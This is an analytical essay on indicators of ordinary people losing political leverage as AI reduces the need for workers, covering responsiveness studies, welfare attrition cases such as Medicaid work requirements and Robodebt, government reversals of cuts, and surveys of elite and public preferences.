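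Enns doubts that the pattern benefits the affluent. Only 17 percent of them supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, in 1986, and the same share supported a larger defense budget in 1989. In the model, the Medicare cut is more likely to pass because fewer of the poor supported it (6 percent, against 30 percent for defense). That is little advantage to the affluent, since so few of them wanted the cut. This is a fair point about the affluent, but it is less reassuring about the poor, whose preferred proposals fail more often, whoever is responsible.

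In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) accepted the methodological criticism but asked Enns whether it changes the political conclusion, since the rich still seem to have more influence than everyone else. Enns replied that many people had taken the claim of zero influence literally. If politicians have always ignored most voters, voters can do nothing, but if politicians do respond, more participation could make them respond more. The two positions are compatible because Gelman was talking about people much richer than the 90th percentile, and Gilens's data contain almost nothing about them.

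Neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply to the 2026 paper, though Enns thanks Gilens for comments on it.

Because the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns recommends using these data only to study the public as a whole, where the result is much clearer. On a scale different from the one above, the slope is 2.95 for the general public and 2.66 for interest groups, both highly significant. When business groups enter the model separately, the slope is 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, though the difference could be due to chance. These groups' positions are almost unrelated to public opinion, so the model can separate their influence from the public's. It still cannot show whose opinions within the public count, because the public's preferences correlate at 0.95 or higher with those of each income group.

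### Results from other studies and countries

The American dispute would matter less if other studies agreed. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. In comparisons of rich and poor, policy responded more to the rich in about two-thirds of cases, more to the poor in 12 percent and about equally in 5 percent. The rest were ambiguous. On the whole, then, the studies found that policy responds more to the rich, although Elkjær and Klitgaard also saw signs that statistically insignificant results were harder to publish.

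The results depended heavily on the choice of model. The most extreme result is that policy follows the rich and moves against the wishes of the poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that researchers have an 8 percent chance of finding this if they analyse each income group separately, and a 59 percent chance if they put several groups into one model. One possible reason is that poorer respondents tend to know less about politics, so surveys measure their preferences less accurately. When two groups want nearly the same things, a model that includes both tends to assign the influence to the group whose preferences are measured more accurately.

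Branham, Soroka and Wlezien avoided the problem by counting who won when a majority of middle-income people and a majority of the affluent disagreed. In Gilens's data, this happened on only about one proposal in ten, and the affluent won 53 percent of the time. The win rate is more intuitive than a slope, but it uses so few proposals that a change from 53 to 60 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance.

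Researchers have also applied Gilens's approach to nearly 2,000 proposals in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The slope for the middle was about half the slope for the affluent, and the slope for the poor was about a quarter of it. When the researchers kept only proposals with a preference gap, the influence of the poor and the middle disappeared, as it had in the United States. Enns did not reanalyse these data, but the method is the same, so this result could have the same cause. The difference between the groups across all proposals does not depend on that restriction, so it is harder to dismiss.

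Elkjær and Klitgaard found that political inequality looked worse outside the United States than in it. This is odd, because most of the other countries have stronger unions, higher turnout and less private money in politics, all of which should give ordinary people more leverage. They also have more generous welfare states. These differences are a reason to suspect a problem with how the studies measure political inequality. Part of the explanation may be that studies of other countries more often put several income groups into one model.

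The result can also depend on how many years a study covers. Elkjær and Iversen studied social spending in 21 democracies and found that short-term changes followed the preferences of the rich, while the long-run level of spending followed those of the middle class. They think this may happen because the rich are better informed and adjust their views sooner when economic conditions change. If so, a study that checks after two or four years could find that the middle class has no influence over a policy that it ultimately decides. More generally, suppose a legislature closes a tenth of the remaining gap between policy and public opinion every year. After four years it has closed only about a third of the original gap, so it looks unresponsive even though policy will eventually nearly match opinion.

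### How long would it take to notice a decline?

Enns did not estimate how quickly a loss of influence would become visible, but his figures allow a rough calculation. The corrected slope of 0.33 for the poor has a standard error of about 0.105, based on 723 proposals over 22 years, or about 33 a year. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of proposals. To compare a period before the decline with an equally long period after it, researchers need approximately

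years in each period = 2 × 22 × (1.96 × standard error ÷ fall in the slope)²,

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the slope fell all the way to zero, this gives 44 × (1.96 × 0.105 ÷ 0.33)², or about 17 years. A decline that only just reaches the threshold on average has an even chance of going undetected, so the last column shows what researchers would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

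| Change | Years in each period, borderline significance | Years in each period, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for the poor falls to zero | 17 | 35 |
| Slope for the poor falls by half | 68 | 140 |
| Slope for the whole public falls to zero | 3 | 6 |
| Slope for the whole public falls by half | 12 | 25 |

The estimates for the whole public use the slope of 2.95, its standard error of 0.40 and all 1,779 proposals. They are much better, but they detect only a government that has stopped responding to nearly everyone. The first row has the same limitation, because the poor's corrected slope stays near 0.31 as long as the affluent have influence, and so can fall to zero only if both groups lose theirs.

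Researchers could assemble the earlier period from old polls, so they would have to wait only for the later period and then another four years for its last outcomes. If the whole public's influence suddenly fell by half ten years before the point of no return, they would reach borderline significance after about 16 years, six years too late even for a legislature that could act at once. The earlier example, in which a government begins to disregard public opinion, assumed that five years of proposals would be enough. By this calculation, five years would be enough to detect only a fall of about four-fifths or more.

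These figures are probably optimistic. They count every proposal as separate evidence, but pollsters often ask about several versions of the same bill. They are also based on a sudden drop, whereas gradual disempowerment would spread the decline over many years, leaving no clear before and after to compare. Nobody publishes a regular series of responsiveness data. Enns describes Gilens's data as the most comprehensive available for the United States, but its polls end in 2002.

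A fall in the slope could also be a false alarm. A deadlocked legislature that passes almost nothing will respond little to anybody, and the slope will recover when the deadlock ends. A change of government can also shift influence between groups for a few years. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that American studies find a bias towards the rich over the poor in about eight in ten cases for Republicans and two in three for Democrats.

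A change in who writes the poll questions can also cause a false alarm. In the European data, 57 percent of the German proposals became law within two years, compared with only 13 percent of the Swedish ones. This is probably because the German questions came from commercial polls, which tend to ask about whatever politicians are currently discussing, while academics designed the Swedish surveys. If commercial firms replaced universities in running a country's surveys, its responsiveness could suddenly appear to change.

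The slope could also fail to show a real loss of influence, because a government can keep following public opinion after it has stopped needing the public. Enns points out that even authoritarian regimes take public opinion into account. Rulers may do so out of goodwill or habit, or because they lose little by it, and β would stay high until they changed their minds. Officials can also persuade people to want what the officials already planned to do, which looks the same in the data as doing what people want.

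The slope also leaves out any proposal that is never included in polls. If powerful groups kept a popular idea off the agenda altogether, pollsters would not ask about it and legislators would never have to reject it.

### Faster substitutes

The simplest way to save time is to wait two years for outcomes instead of four, which gave very similar results in the study of the four European countries. But most of the delay comes from having too few proposals.

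Legislative votes are available the same day, and each one provides a data point for every member. Larry Bartels used them to argue that US senators respond most to the affluent and not at all to the poor. But Bhatti and Erikson repeated the analysis with two much larger surveys and found no such difference. Members of a party also tend to vote together, so a hundred senators provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Politicians also risk little when they vote on a bill that everyone knows will fail.

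Referendums show what people want when the result counts, and they avoid survey errors. Brunner, Ross and Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighborhoods voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer areas were less represented. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested tracking how often Swiss voters overturn laws passed by parliament, and whether lower-income voters are the ones who object. This indicator would be quick, but referendums usually concern the most controversial laws, and well-funded groups often start them. Most countries also hold too few referendums for this to be useful.

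Enns also recommends experiments. In an audit study, researchers send politicians similar requests from different kinds of people and compare the replies. They could repeat this every year and have results within weeks. Because the researchers decide who asks for what, the similarity of rich and poor people's preferences is no longer a problem. However, a politician's reply doesn't show whether the person who wrote has any influence over legislation. Legislators could also soon use good AI assistants to reply promptly and warmly to everyone, and the study would then measure how the assistants treat people rather than how the legislators do.

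Counting the bills that politicians introduce would cover at least part of the agenda. Kuziemko, Longuet-Marx and Naidu (2026) did this in *Compensate the Losers?* for "predistribution", policies that raise people's earnings before taxes and benefits, such as higher minimum wages, job guarantees and stronger unions. They found that the number of such bills introduced by Democratic House Speakers has halved since the 1970s. A study of outcomes could have missed this decline, because it would not record a failure for a bill that was never introduced. But bills take little effort to write, many are only for show, and a party may drop an idea because its voters have changed.

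Kuziemko and colleagues also report that unions' share of donations to Democrats from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, fell from 90 to 40 percent between 1968 and 1980. This share measures leverage more directly than any slope does, since a party that gets most of this money from unions would be much worse off if they withheld it. The fall also came before the decline in workers' extra pay that Stansbury and Summers measured from the early 1980s onward. But new laws in the 1970s made it easier for corporations to donate, so the share could have fallen even if unions gave as much as ever.

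## What does the loss of welfare benefits reveal?

Studies of political responsiveness compare public opinion with the laws passed. But a government can take away a good deal of welfare support without passing a law, by requiring more paperwork, closing offices or letting prices rise faster than benefits. If it no longer needs some of its people, it might cut their support this way before it does anything more visible.

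### Removals, reach and real value

No statistical agency publishes a "welfare attrition rate", and the phrase has no standard definition. It could mean any of these:

removal rate = recipients removed during a period who still qualified ÷ recipients at the start

reach = people who receive the benefit ÷ people who need it

yearly loss of real value = 1 − (1 + rise in the benefit) ÷ (1 + inflation)

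Suppose 1,000 families need help and 600 receive $500 a month. Over a year the agency removes 90 families, of whom 60 still qualify, and admits 30 new ones. The removal rate, which counts only families that still qualify, is 60 ÷ 600, or 10 percent. If 1,000 families still need help, reach has fallen from 60 to 54 percent. If prices rose 3 percent and the benefit stayed at $500, it lost 2.9 percent of its real value. Together, these changes mean that needy families receive about 13 percent less in real terms than a year earlier (0.90 × 0.971 = 0.874).

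The removal rate is the hardest to measure, because an agency knows whom it removed but often doesn't know which of them still qualified. Agencies can count procedural terminations, which end a benefit because of paperwork, but some of those people had found a better job and didn't bother to reply. The removal rate also leaves out everyone who never applied. Reach includes them, but it depends on how statisticians define who is needy. Calculating real value requires only two published numbers.

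### Policy drift

In 2004 the American political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term "policy drift" for the erosion of support when circumstances change and the rules don't. Opponents can weaken a program just by blocking the updates that would keep it working. This is usually easier than repealing it, and nobody has to vote for a cut.

The United States pays a basic income supplement to poor people who are old, blind or disabled, but only if they own very little. Congress set the limit for a single person at $2,000 in 1989 and left it there for more than three decades. If the limit had kept up with prices, it would have been over $5,000 by 2025. Inflation made the rule stricter every year without a new decision for anyone to protest.

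Cash assistance for poor families has also lost value. CLASP (2022), an anti-poverty organisation, found that 26 states and the District of Columbia had let these payments lose an average of 30 percent of their purchasing power since 1996. That is a little over 1 percent a year, which a family would hardly notice from one year to the next.

AI could cause drift even if prices were stable. American unemployment insurance pays people who have recently lost a job. If employers mostly respond to AI by not hiring young people, as the payroll data suggest, many of those affected will never have held a job that would qualify them.

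### Who is costly to cut?

Supporting people costs money, so a government always has some reason to cut benefits. But cuts can also harm the government if the people who lose benefits can retaliate or if somebody else needs those people. Voters may turn to the opposition, crowds may riot, and employers may complain that their staff are too ill to work. A government will tend to spare people when the reaction would harm it more than the savings would help. If it starts to cut benefits for people it used to spare, one explanation is that it no longer needs or fears them as much.

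There are others. A government may be short of money, or voters may have changed their minds about who deserves help.

Pensioners are an obvious test of the argument. Most of them no longer work, yet many countries protect their benefits better than anyone else's. US Social Security pensions, for instance, rise automatically with prices. Pensioners evidently don't have to be useful to employers to keep their benefits. The likeliest reason is that there are many of them and they vote, though it also helps that younger people expect to grow old and that many pensioners feel they have paid for what they get. This gives some reason to hope that votes can replace the leverage that comes from work. It also means that attrition of benefits is mainly a sign of lost political leverage, since pensions could stay the same even if employers stopped needing people altogether.

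Cuts that most people support are a more serious problem. Polls have generally found that most Americans favor work requirements for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) reports that supporters believe the rules help people out of poverty and would save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. When a legislature cuts a minority's benefits because the majority wants it to, the majority is using its influence. The minority may have lost leverage, or may never have had much.

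Whatever their merits today, work requirements matter for gradual disempowerment because they make benefits depend on employers' need for workers. If that need declined, people who couldn't find work would also lose their benefits, which would weaken their fallback in any later bargaining over pay.

### Paperwork

Researchers call the time, knowledge and stress that a program demands of people its administrative burden. The largest recent example followed the pandemic. From March 2020 to March 2023 a federal rule stopped states from removing people from Medicaid. By the end, more than 94 million people were enrolled in Medicaid and a related program for children, over 22 million more than in February 2020, according to KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker*. (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

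States then reviewed everyone enrolled in Medicaid. KFF's *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* reports that over 56 million people kept their coverage and over 25 million lost it, with losses making up 31 percent of completed reviews. Of those who lost coverage, 69 percent lost it for procedural reasons, so procedural terminations made up about 21 percent of completed reviews.

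Nobody knows exactly how many of these people still qualified. Alabama officials said that about a quarter of the people they removed were enrolled again within 90 days (Fortune, 2024). Most people who return that quickly had probably qualified all along. If Alabama was typical, at least about 8 percent of the people reviewed, and possibly as many as 21 percent, lost coverage they were entitled to. The range is this wide even though the program is large and has monthly data.

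States also differed widely. Montana removed 57 percent of the people it reviewed and North Carolina 12 percent, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*, which attributes the range partly to renewal policies and partly to some states expanding eligibility. Much of the difference must come from how states run the program, since poor people in North Carolina are unlikely to have had several times as much leverage as those in Montana.

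Two studies isolate the effect of administration more cleanly. People who receive food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) have to prove periodically that they still qualify, and the process includes an interview. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) compares people whose interviews were scheduled earlier and later in that process. Later interviews, which leave less time to rebook a missed appointment, reduced successful renewals by 22 percent, so some of the people who failed to renew must still have been eligible. Most of the people affected soon returned, but a quarter stayed off the program for over a year. The people who lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average recipient.

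Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out*, studied what happened when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The timing of closures was effectively random, so they compared areas that had lost an office with similar areas that had not lost one yet. Applications fell by 10 percent (3.3 per zip code per quarter) and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent (2.6 per zip code per quarter). If the closures reduced awards only by deterring people from applying, about four in five of those deterred would have qualified, compared with about half of applicants normally. Longer queues at the remaining offices mattered more than longer journeys. A removal rate would not count any of these people because they never got onto the rolls.

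Neither study suggests that anyone set out to deprive eligible people of benefits. But an agency that drops them by accident will fix the problem sooner if their complaints reach someone it has to answer to. Persistent administrative burden is therefore weak evidence that claimants have little leverage, even when nobody intended the burden.

### Work requirements from Arkansas to Nebraska

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to make some adults work for their Medicaid coverage. People aged 30 to 49 had to complete 20 hours a week of work or other approved activities, or qualify for an exemption. About 18,000 had lost coverage by April 2019, when a federal judge put the policy on hold.

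*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (Sommers, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares a late-2019 survey of 2,706 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states with surveys from 2016 and 2018. Employment had not increased, and most of the coverage losses had reversed after the ruling. An earlier survey by the same team found that over 95 percent of the people subject to the work requirement already met it or should have been exempt, so most of those who lost coverage probably still qualified.

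*The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) later checked these results using national survey data. It attributes a rise of 4.4 percentage points in the uninsured share of 30- to 49-year-olds to the policy, and found no such rise among younger and older adults, whom the rule didn't cover. It also found no significant effect on employment. The Paragon Health Institute disputes that losing coverage does much harm, arguing that the link between insurance and health is tenuous. That argument concerns people's well-being more than their bargaining power, since they still lost a benefit they were entitled to and needed a judge to restore it.

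Arkansas also tried the policy when unemployment was low. Brookings' *How would implementing an Arkansas-style work requirement affect Medicaid enrollment* notes that the state's rate never exceeded 3.7 percent during that time, and that more people might lose coverage when fewer have jobs, partly because states could confirm compliance through job records for fewer people.

A federal law of July 2025 extended Medicaid work requirements to most of the country from January 2027. The requirements apply to adults covered through Medicaid's expansion, which insured nearly 20 million people in 2025. Parents of younger children, people too ill to work and some others are exempt. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the requirements to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

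Nebraska began its Medicaid work mandate early, in May 2026 for new applicants and in July for people already enrolled. KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports that state officials expected about 72 percent of the 70,000 people affected wouldn't have to do anything, because government databases already showed that they worked or were exempt. The remaining people, nearly 20,000, would have to prove that they worked or were exempt.

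By the end of September, at least 1,090 Nebraskans had lost Medicaid coverage or failed to get it. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) calculates that 92 percent of those who lost coverage at renewal had not supplied the information the state asked for. The numbers are small so far, but the state did not enroll another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", and its data don't show how many of them also had trouble with paperwork.

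### Cash and food assistance

The longest data series on attrition covers American cash assistance. In 1996 Congress replaced the existing program for poor families with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which added time limits and stricter work requirements. The reach of cash assistance has declined since then, except for a very small improvement in 2023.

| Year | Families on cash assistance per 100 families in poverty |
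|---|---|
| 1996 | 68 |
| 2010 | 27 |
| 2020 | 21 |
| 2022 | 19 |
| 2023 | 20 |

The 1996 and 2020 figures come from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Cash Assistance Should Reach Millions More Families to Lessen Hardship*. The 2010 figure comes from KyPolicy, a Kentucky research group, and the last two come from *AFDC and TANF Caseload and Poverty Data*, by Bowden, Azevedo-McCaffrey and Manansala. Reach fell by an average of 4.4 percent a year.

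Some of the early decline in enrollment was good news, because many single mothers found jobs in the late 1990s, but that can't explain all of it. KyPolicy reports that enrollment fell by 58 percent between 1995 and 2010 while the number of families in poverty rose by 17 percent. In the Congressional Research Service report *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, Falk (2023) also describes a decline among people who still met the eligibility rules. In 2025 dollars, spending on cash assistance dropped from nearly $28 billion in 1997 to $8.4 billion in 2024 (CLASP, 2026).

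This series would have been an accurate warning for poor single parents, who lost a source of support and have not regained it. As a warning about people in general, it would have been active for 27 years. During that time, SNAP grew from under 20 million recipients in 2000 to more than 47 million in 2013, and most states expanded Medicaid. An indicator based on a single program can't show whether a government is abandoning poor people or helping them in other ways.

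Food assistance is also shrinking. The 2025 law extended SNAP's work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. It also ended eligibility for some lawful immigrants and made it harder for states to suspend the time limits where unemployment is high. The number of recipients fell 14 percent, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, according to Newsday's *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* (Blake, 2026) reports that this is the lowest level in 17 years, and that 1.6 million fewer children receive benefits in the 29 states with data by age.

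The Congressional Budget Office had expected SNAP enrollment to decline, but by May it was already about as low as the office's forecast for 2030, according to ABC News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation told ABC News that it would be a step forward if people were leaving because they had found work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Tracker*, which is highly critical of the law, argues that reduced need is very unlikely to be the cause, since unemployment has stayed at about 4 percent. That seems right, but it is still too early to know how many of those who left were no longer eligible under the new rules and how many lost benefits because of paperwork.

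Arizona shows that early figures can mislead. Its enrollment was down 54 percent by May 2026 but only 43 percent by October, and state officials told the Associated Press that the drop came from their struggle to implement the new rules. Better administration could restore part of the loss without changing anyone's bargaining power.

Financial incentives could make other losses last. From October 2027, states must pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs if they make too many payment errors. Advocates for recipients fear that states will turn down difficult cases to avoid the risk of error.

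### Debts raised by computer

A state can also take back benefits it has already paid. In 2016 Australia automated its search for people it had overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

Averaging income over the year gives wrong results for anyone whose income is irregular. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half earned A$26,000. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid earnings while she was unemployed. She then had to prove her innocence, often with payslips from years before. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and the automated system could handle that many in a week.

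People complained publicly within months, and in 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, so few other people could use them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case before the Federal Court. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. In July 2023, seven years after the scheme started, a royal commission reported on what had gone wrong.

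Dutch tax officials spent years demanding that parents repay their entire childcare benefit over small mistakes, and treated many as fraudsters. From 2013 they chose which claims to check using a self-learning program that gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, about three years after officials had stopped their payments. The country's highest administrative court allowed more lenient repayment from October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later. Many of the tens of thousands of affected parents waited years more for compensation.

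Enrollment figures would not have revealed either scandal. Robodebt mostly pursued people for past payments, so the number of current recipients barely reflected it. The share of appeals that claimants win would have been a much better signal, if someone had published it. Judges, journalists, an ombudsman and a few persistent legislators did most to correct the mistakes, and the people affected could do little on their own.

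Automation can help recipients. After the pandemic, 61 percent of Medicaid renewals were automatic, which spared people the paperwork. But automation also changes how much staff time a government needs to act against a large number of people, and how many officials could object.

### Shrinking rolls and false alarms

The number of people on benefits falls for many reasons unrelated to bargaining power, including plentiful jobs and the expiry of emergency rules. Counting removals would have produced a false alarm during the review of Medicaid after the pandemic. Over 25 million people lost coverage, yet about 10 million more people were enrolled afterwards than before the pandemic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Despite redeterminations, Medicaid enrollment is higher than pre-pandemic levels*.

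Counting recipients can also miss a real loss of benefits. Suppose AI put many people out of work, so that the number in need rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while the number of recipients rose from 600 to 700. That is a sixth more recipients, but reach, the share of people in need who receive benefits, would have fallen from 60 to 47 percent. Reach is therefore a better indicator than the number of recipients, and average reach across all major programs is better than reach in a single program.

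Unfortunately, these data also arrive more slowly. SNAP enrollment figures appear after about three months, while the cash assistance series still ends in 2023. Establishing who was eligible takes even longer, and researchers were still publishing new estimates for Arkansas seven years after the event.

The lead time could still be long. People who depend on benefits tend to have little leverage already, so a government that needed its citizens less could cut those benefits well before it risked cutting pensions or restricting the vote. But false alarms are common for the same reason, since governments have cut support for people with little leverage for as long as such support has existed. And a state made rich by AI might not cut anything. It could pay generous benefits out of habit or goodwill to people who had no means of insisting on them, and the loss of benefits would then give no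 warning because it would not occur.

### Does the government back down?

We can also look at what happens after a cut. If people object and the government retreats, they probably still have some leverage. If the government ignores objections that would once have made it retreat, they may have lost that leverage. This reversal test is only a proposal, but Britain provided two good examples in 2025.

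In July 2024 the new Labour government took the winter fuel payment, worth £200 or £300, away from about 10 million pensioners and kept it only for the poorest. The decision was very unpopular, and Labour did badly in local elections in May 2025. In June the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes up to £35,000, about three-quarters of them.

In March 2025 the same government proposed stricter rules for a benefit that helps disabled people with extra costs. Together with related changes, this was meant to save around £5 billion a year. More than 120 of the government's own MPs threatened to block the bill, and on July 1 the government dropped the new rules pending a review. It kept a large cut to a different health-related benefit, mostly for people who claim from April 2026 onward. Most of these future claimants don't yet know they will need the benefit, so they are in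 a poor position to protest.

| Cut | Start or announcement | Retreat | Time taken | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British disability benefit | March 2025 | July 2025 | Under 4 months | Revolt in the governing party |
| British winter fuel payment | July 2024 | June 2025, mostly | 11 months | Probably voters |
| Arkansas work requirement | June 2018 | April 2019 | 10 months | A federal judge |
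| Robodebt | 2016 | November 2019 | Over 3 years | A court case |
| Dutch childcare benefit | 2014 or earlier | October 2019 to January 2021 | At least 5 years | Court, ombudsman, press and parliament |
| Frozen US asset limit | 1989 | None | Over 35 years | Nothing |

The last column matters as much as the speed. Voters who force a retreat have leverage in the full sense, because the government would be worse off without their support. People who keep their benefits because of a court ruling are more like the heir to the family trust, whose allowance continues because a court can make the trustees pay. That protection is valuable, but it depends on the government obeying its courts. The British disability case falls in between. The members of parliament had leverage over their government, but some may have acted out of fear of voters and others out of sympathy, which could run out.

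The frozen asset limit shows that the test doesn't work for drift, because there is no moment when people would think to protest. A government that expects strong opposition may also never propose the cut, so there may be no reversals even when people have a lot of leverage. Researchers would have to count the cuts that governments attempt as well as those they withdraw.

There may also be too few cases to detect a change. Suppose a country attempts 20 major cuts in one decade and withdraws 10, then attempts 20 in the next and withdraws 5. The rate of reversal has halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance (it is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96). Counting smaller cuts or pooling several countries would help if researchers could agree in advance on what counts as a reversal.

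The United States is now running something like this test. On November 13, 2026, the federal government let states wait until July 2027 before cutting anyone off under the Medicaid work requirement. States have until December 11 to decide, and about a dozen have said they will wait. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats, who campaigned against the rules and take control of Congress in January, claimed the delay as a victory. They also want to reverse the changes, but the president can veto a repeal. The delay addresses the states' complaint that their computer systems weren't ready. It would count as a retreat only if Congress or the administration later relaxed the requirement itself.

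## Does a gap between elite and public preferences give earlier warning?

A benefit cut shows how a government treats people only after the government has decided on the cut. Powerful people's preferences usually change before their actions do, and a survey can measure those preferences within weeks. A gap between elite and public preferences could therefore be the earliest of the four indicators. It could also be the least informative, because powerful people often want things they can't get.

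### From a gap to a loss

For elites to use policy against the public's wishes, three things have to be true.

1. They want something from policy that most people don't.
2. They can get it without the public's consent or cooperation.
3. They go ahead.

Opinion surveys are evidence only about what elites want. Suppose someone puts the chance that elites will come to want much less public schooling at 30 percent, the chance that they could then get their way without the public at 20 percent, and the chance that they would go through with it at 50 percent. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3 percent. If a survey then made it certain that elites want much less schooling, the figure would rise only to 10 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about leverage, meaning whether elites still need the public, and a survey of preferences can't settle that.

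The employer in the bargaining example always wanted to pay the worker 10, but paid 35 because it would have lost output without her. The machine reduced her leverage without changing the gap between their preferences.

People can also lose leverage while elite and public preferences still match. A company's directors may want to keep their staff but replace them anyway because competitors have done so. Or elites may stop needing the public while still wanting the same things it does, and surveys would then show no gap until elites changed their minds.

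The indicator is most plausible for policies that elites used to support because they needed capable people, such as schools and public health. It would be meaningful if business leaders backed good schools for everyone while they were short of skilled staff, then became less supportive as AI took over the work. A growing disagreement about the death penalty would not be meaningful in the same way, because that issue has little to do with whether elites need capable people.

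### The affluent are not the very rich

"Elite" could refer to officials, the very rich, business leaders or AI developers, and each group can do different things without the public. Officials control the police and the benefit system, the very rich finance campaigns, business leaders decide whom to hire, and AI developers decide what their systems will do and for whom. Averaging the four groups' preferences would be a mistake, because the average might not change if officials' preferences moved towards the public's while AI developers' preferences moved away.

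Instead of these groups, researchers have mostly studied people at the 90th percentile of income, because ordinary polls include enough of them. The responsiveness studies showed that their preferences correlate at 0.94 with those of middle-income people. Enns compared the very rich with the general public, using 66 policy questions from a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, and found a correlation of only 0.67 between the two groups' preferences.

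These two numbers limit how well the affluent can represent the very rich. If one group closely follows the middle, it can't also closely follow a group that doesn't. The highest possible correlation between the affluent and the very rich is

0.94 × 0.67 + √[(1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.67²)] = 0.88,

and the lowest is 0.38. Even in the best case, then, the affluent resemble the middle more than they resemble the very rich. Enns reached the same conclusion by trying to simulate data in which they didn't, which turned out to be mathematically impossible. The two correlations come from different questions asked in different years, so the limits are approximate, but the error would have to be considerable to reverse the result.

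An indicator that uses income percentiles could stay flat while the preferences of the very rich moved far from everyone else's. The Heritage Foundation (2017) wrote that there was no evidence of the affluent drifting away from the average voter as inequality grew. That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring if the people with the most political influence are much richer than the affluent.

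### Asking the powerful directly

The Chicago survey is the best-known attempt to question the very rich directly. Interviewers reached 104 people in the first half of 2011, and the median wealth in the sample that Enns used was $7.5 million. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) compares the survey answers with national polls.

| Statement | Wealthy who agree | Public who agree |
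|---|---|---|
| The federal government should spend whatever is necessary on really good public schools for all children | 35% | 87% |
| The minimum wage should keep every family with a full-time worker out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| The government should see to it that everyone who wants work can find it | 19% | 68% |

The survey found enormous gaps on the policies where one would look for a sign that elites no longer need other people, but it took place in 2011, when employers still needed workers. Some wealthy respondents may also have wanted good schools but objected to the phrase "whatever is necessary", or to giving the job to the federal government. Only a change from the 2011 level could be a warning, though a similar result today would alarm anyone who didn't know about the earlier one.

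Less wealthy millionaires seem to hold different views. In 2024 the polling company Survation surveyed more than 2,300 people in G20 countries who had over $1 million to invest, and 74 percent favored higher taxes on wealth. This result calls for some caution because Patriotic Millionaires, which campaigns for such taxes, commissioned the poll. The $1 million threshold is also far below the typical fortune in the Chicago sample.

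Technology founders are a more interesting case because some of them may end up controlling advanced AI. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of 691 founders and chief executives of technology companies, most of them millionaires. It also reports surveys of 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

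Most founders supported redistribution, with 83 percent in favor of higher taxes on incomes over $1 million and 82 percent in favor of universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 percent also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 33 percent of Democrats in the general public. No other group in the study combined these views.

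This is probably the most revealing result in the literature for our question. The founders were willing to give people money but opposed some of the things that give people power over their employers. They would have seemed generous if the gap were measured only on taxes and health care, and hostile if it were measured only on unions. An index that averaged all the issues would have hidden both facts. If such people came to run an economy that didn't need workers, the public might receive an income but depend on their goodwill to keep it.

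Their views also don't seem to come from needing workers less. Broockman and colleagues found much the same pattern among Stanford computer science students who had not yet founded a company, but not among biology students. They suggest that the industry attracts people who already admire markets and entrepreneurs. Technology's share of the 400 richest Americans has tripled over several decades, so the average opinion of the very rich could have shifted a good deal even if no individual's views changed.

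Surveys like these are still too small and too rare to serve as an alarm. With about 100 respondents each, two surveys must differ by about 14 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With roughly 600 each, the number of US-based founders in the technology study, they must differ by about 6 points. If elite support for public schools fell by 2 points a year, it would take seven years to detect the decline with annual surveys of 100 people, and about three years with surveys of 600.

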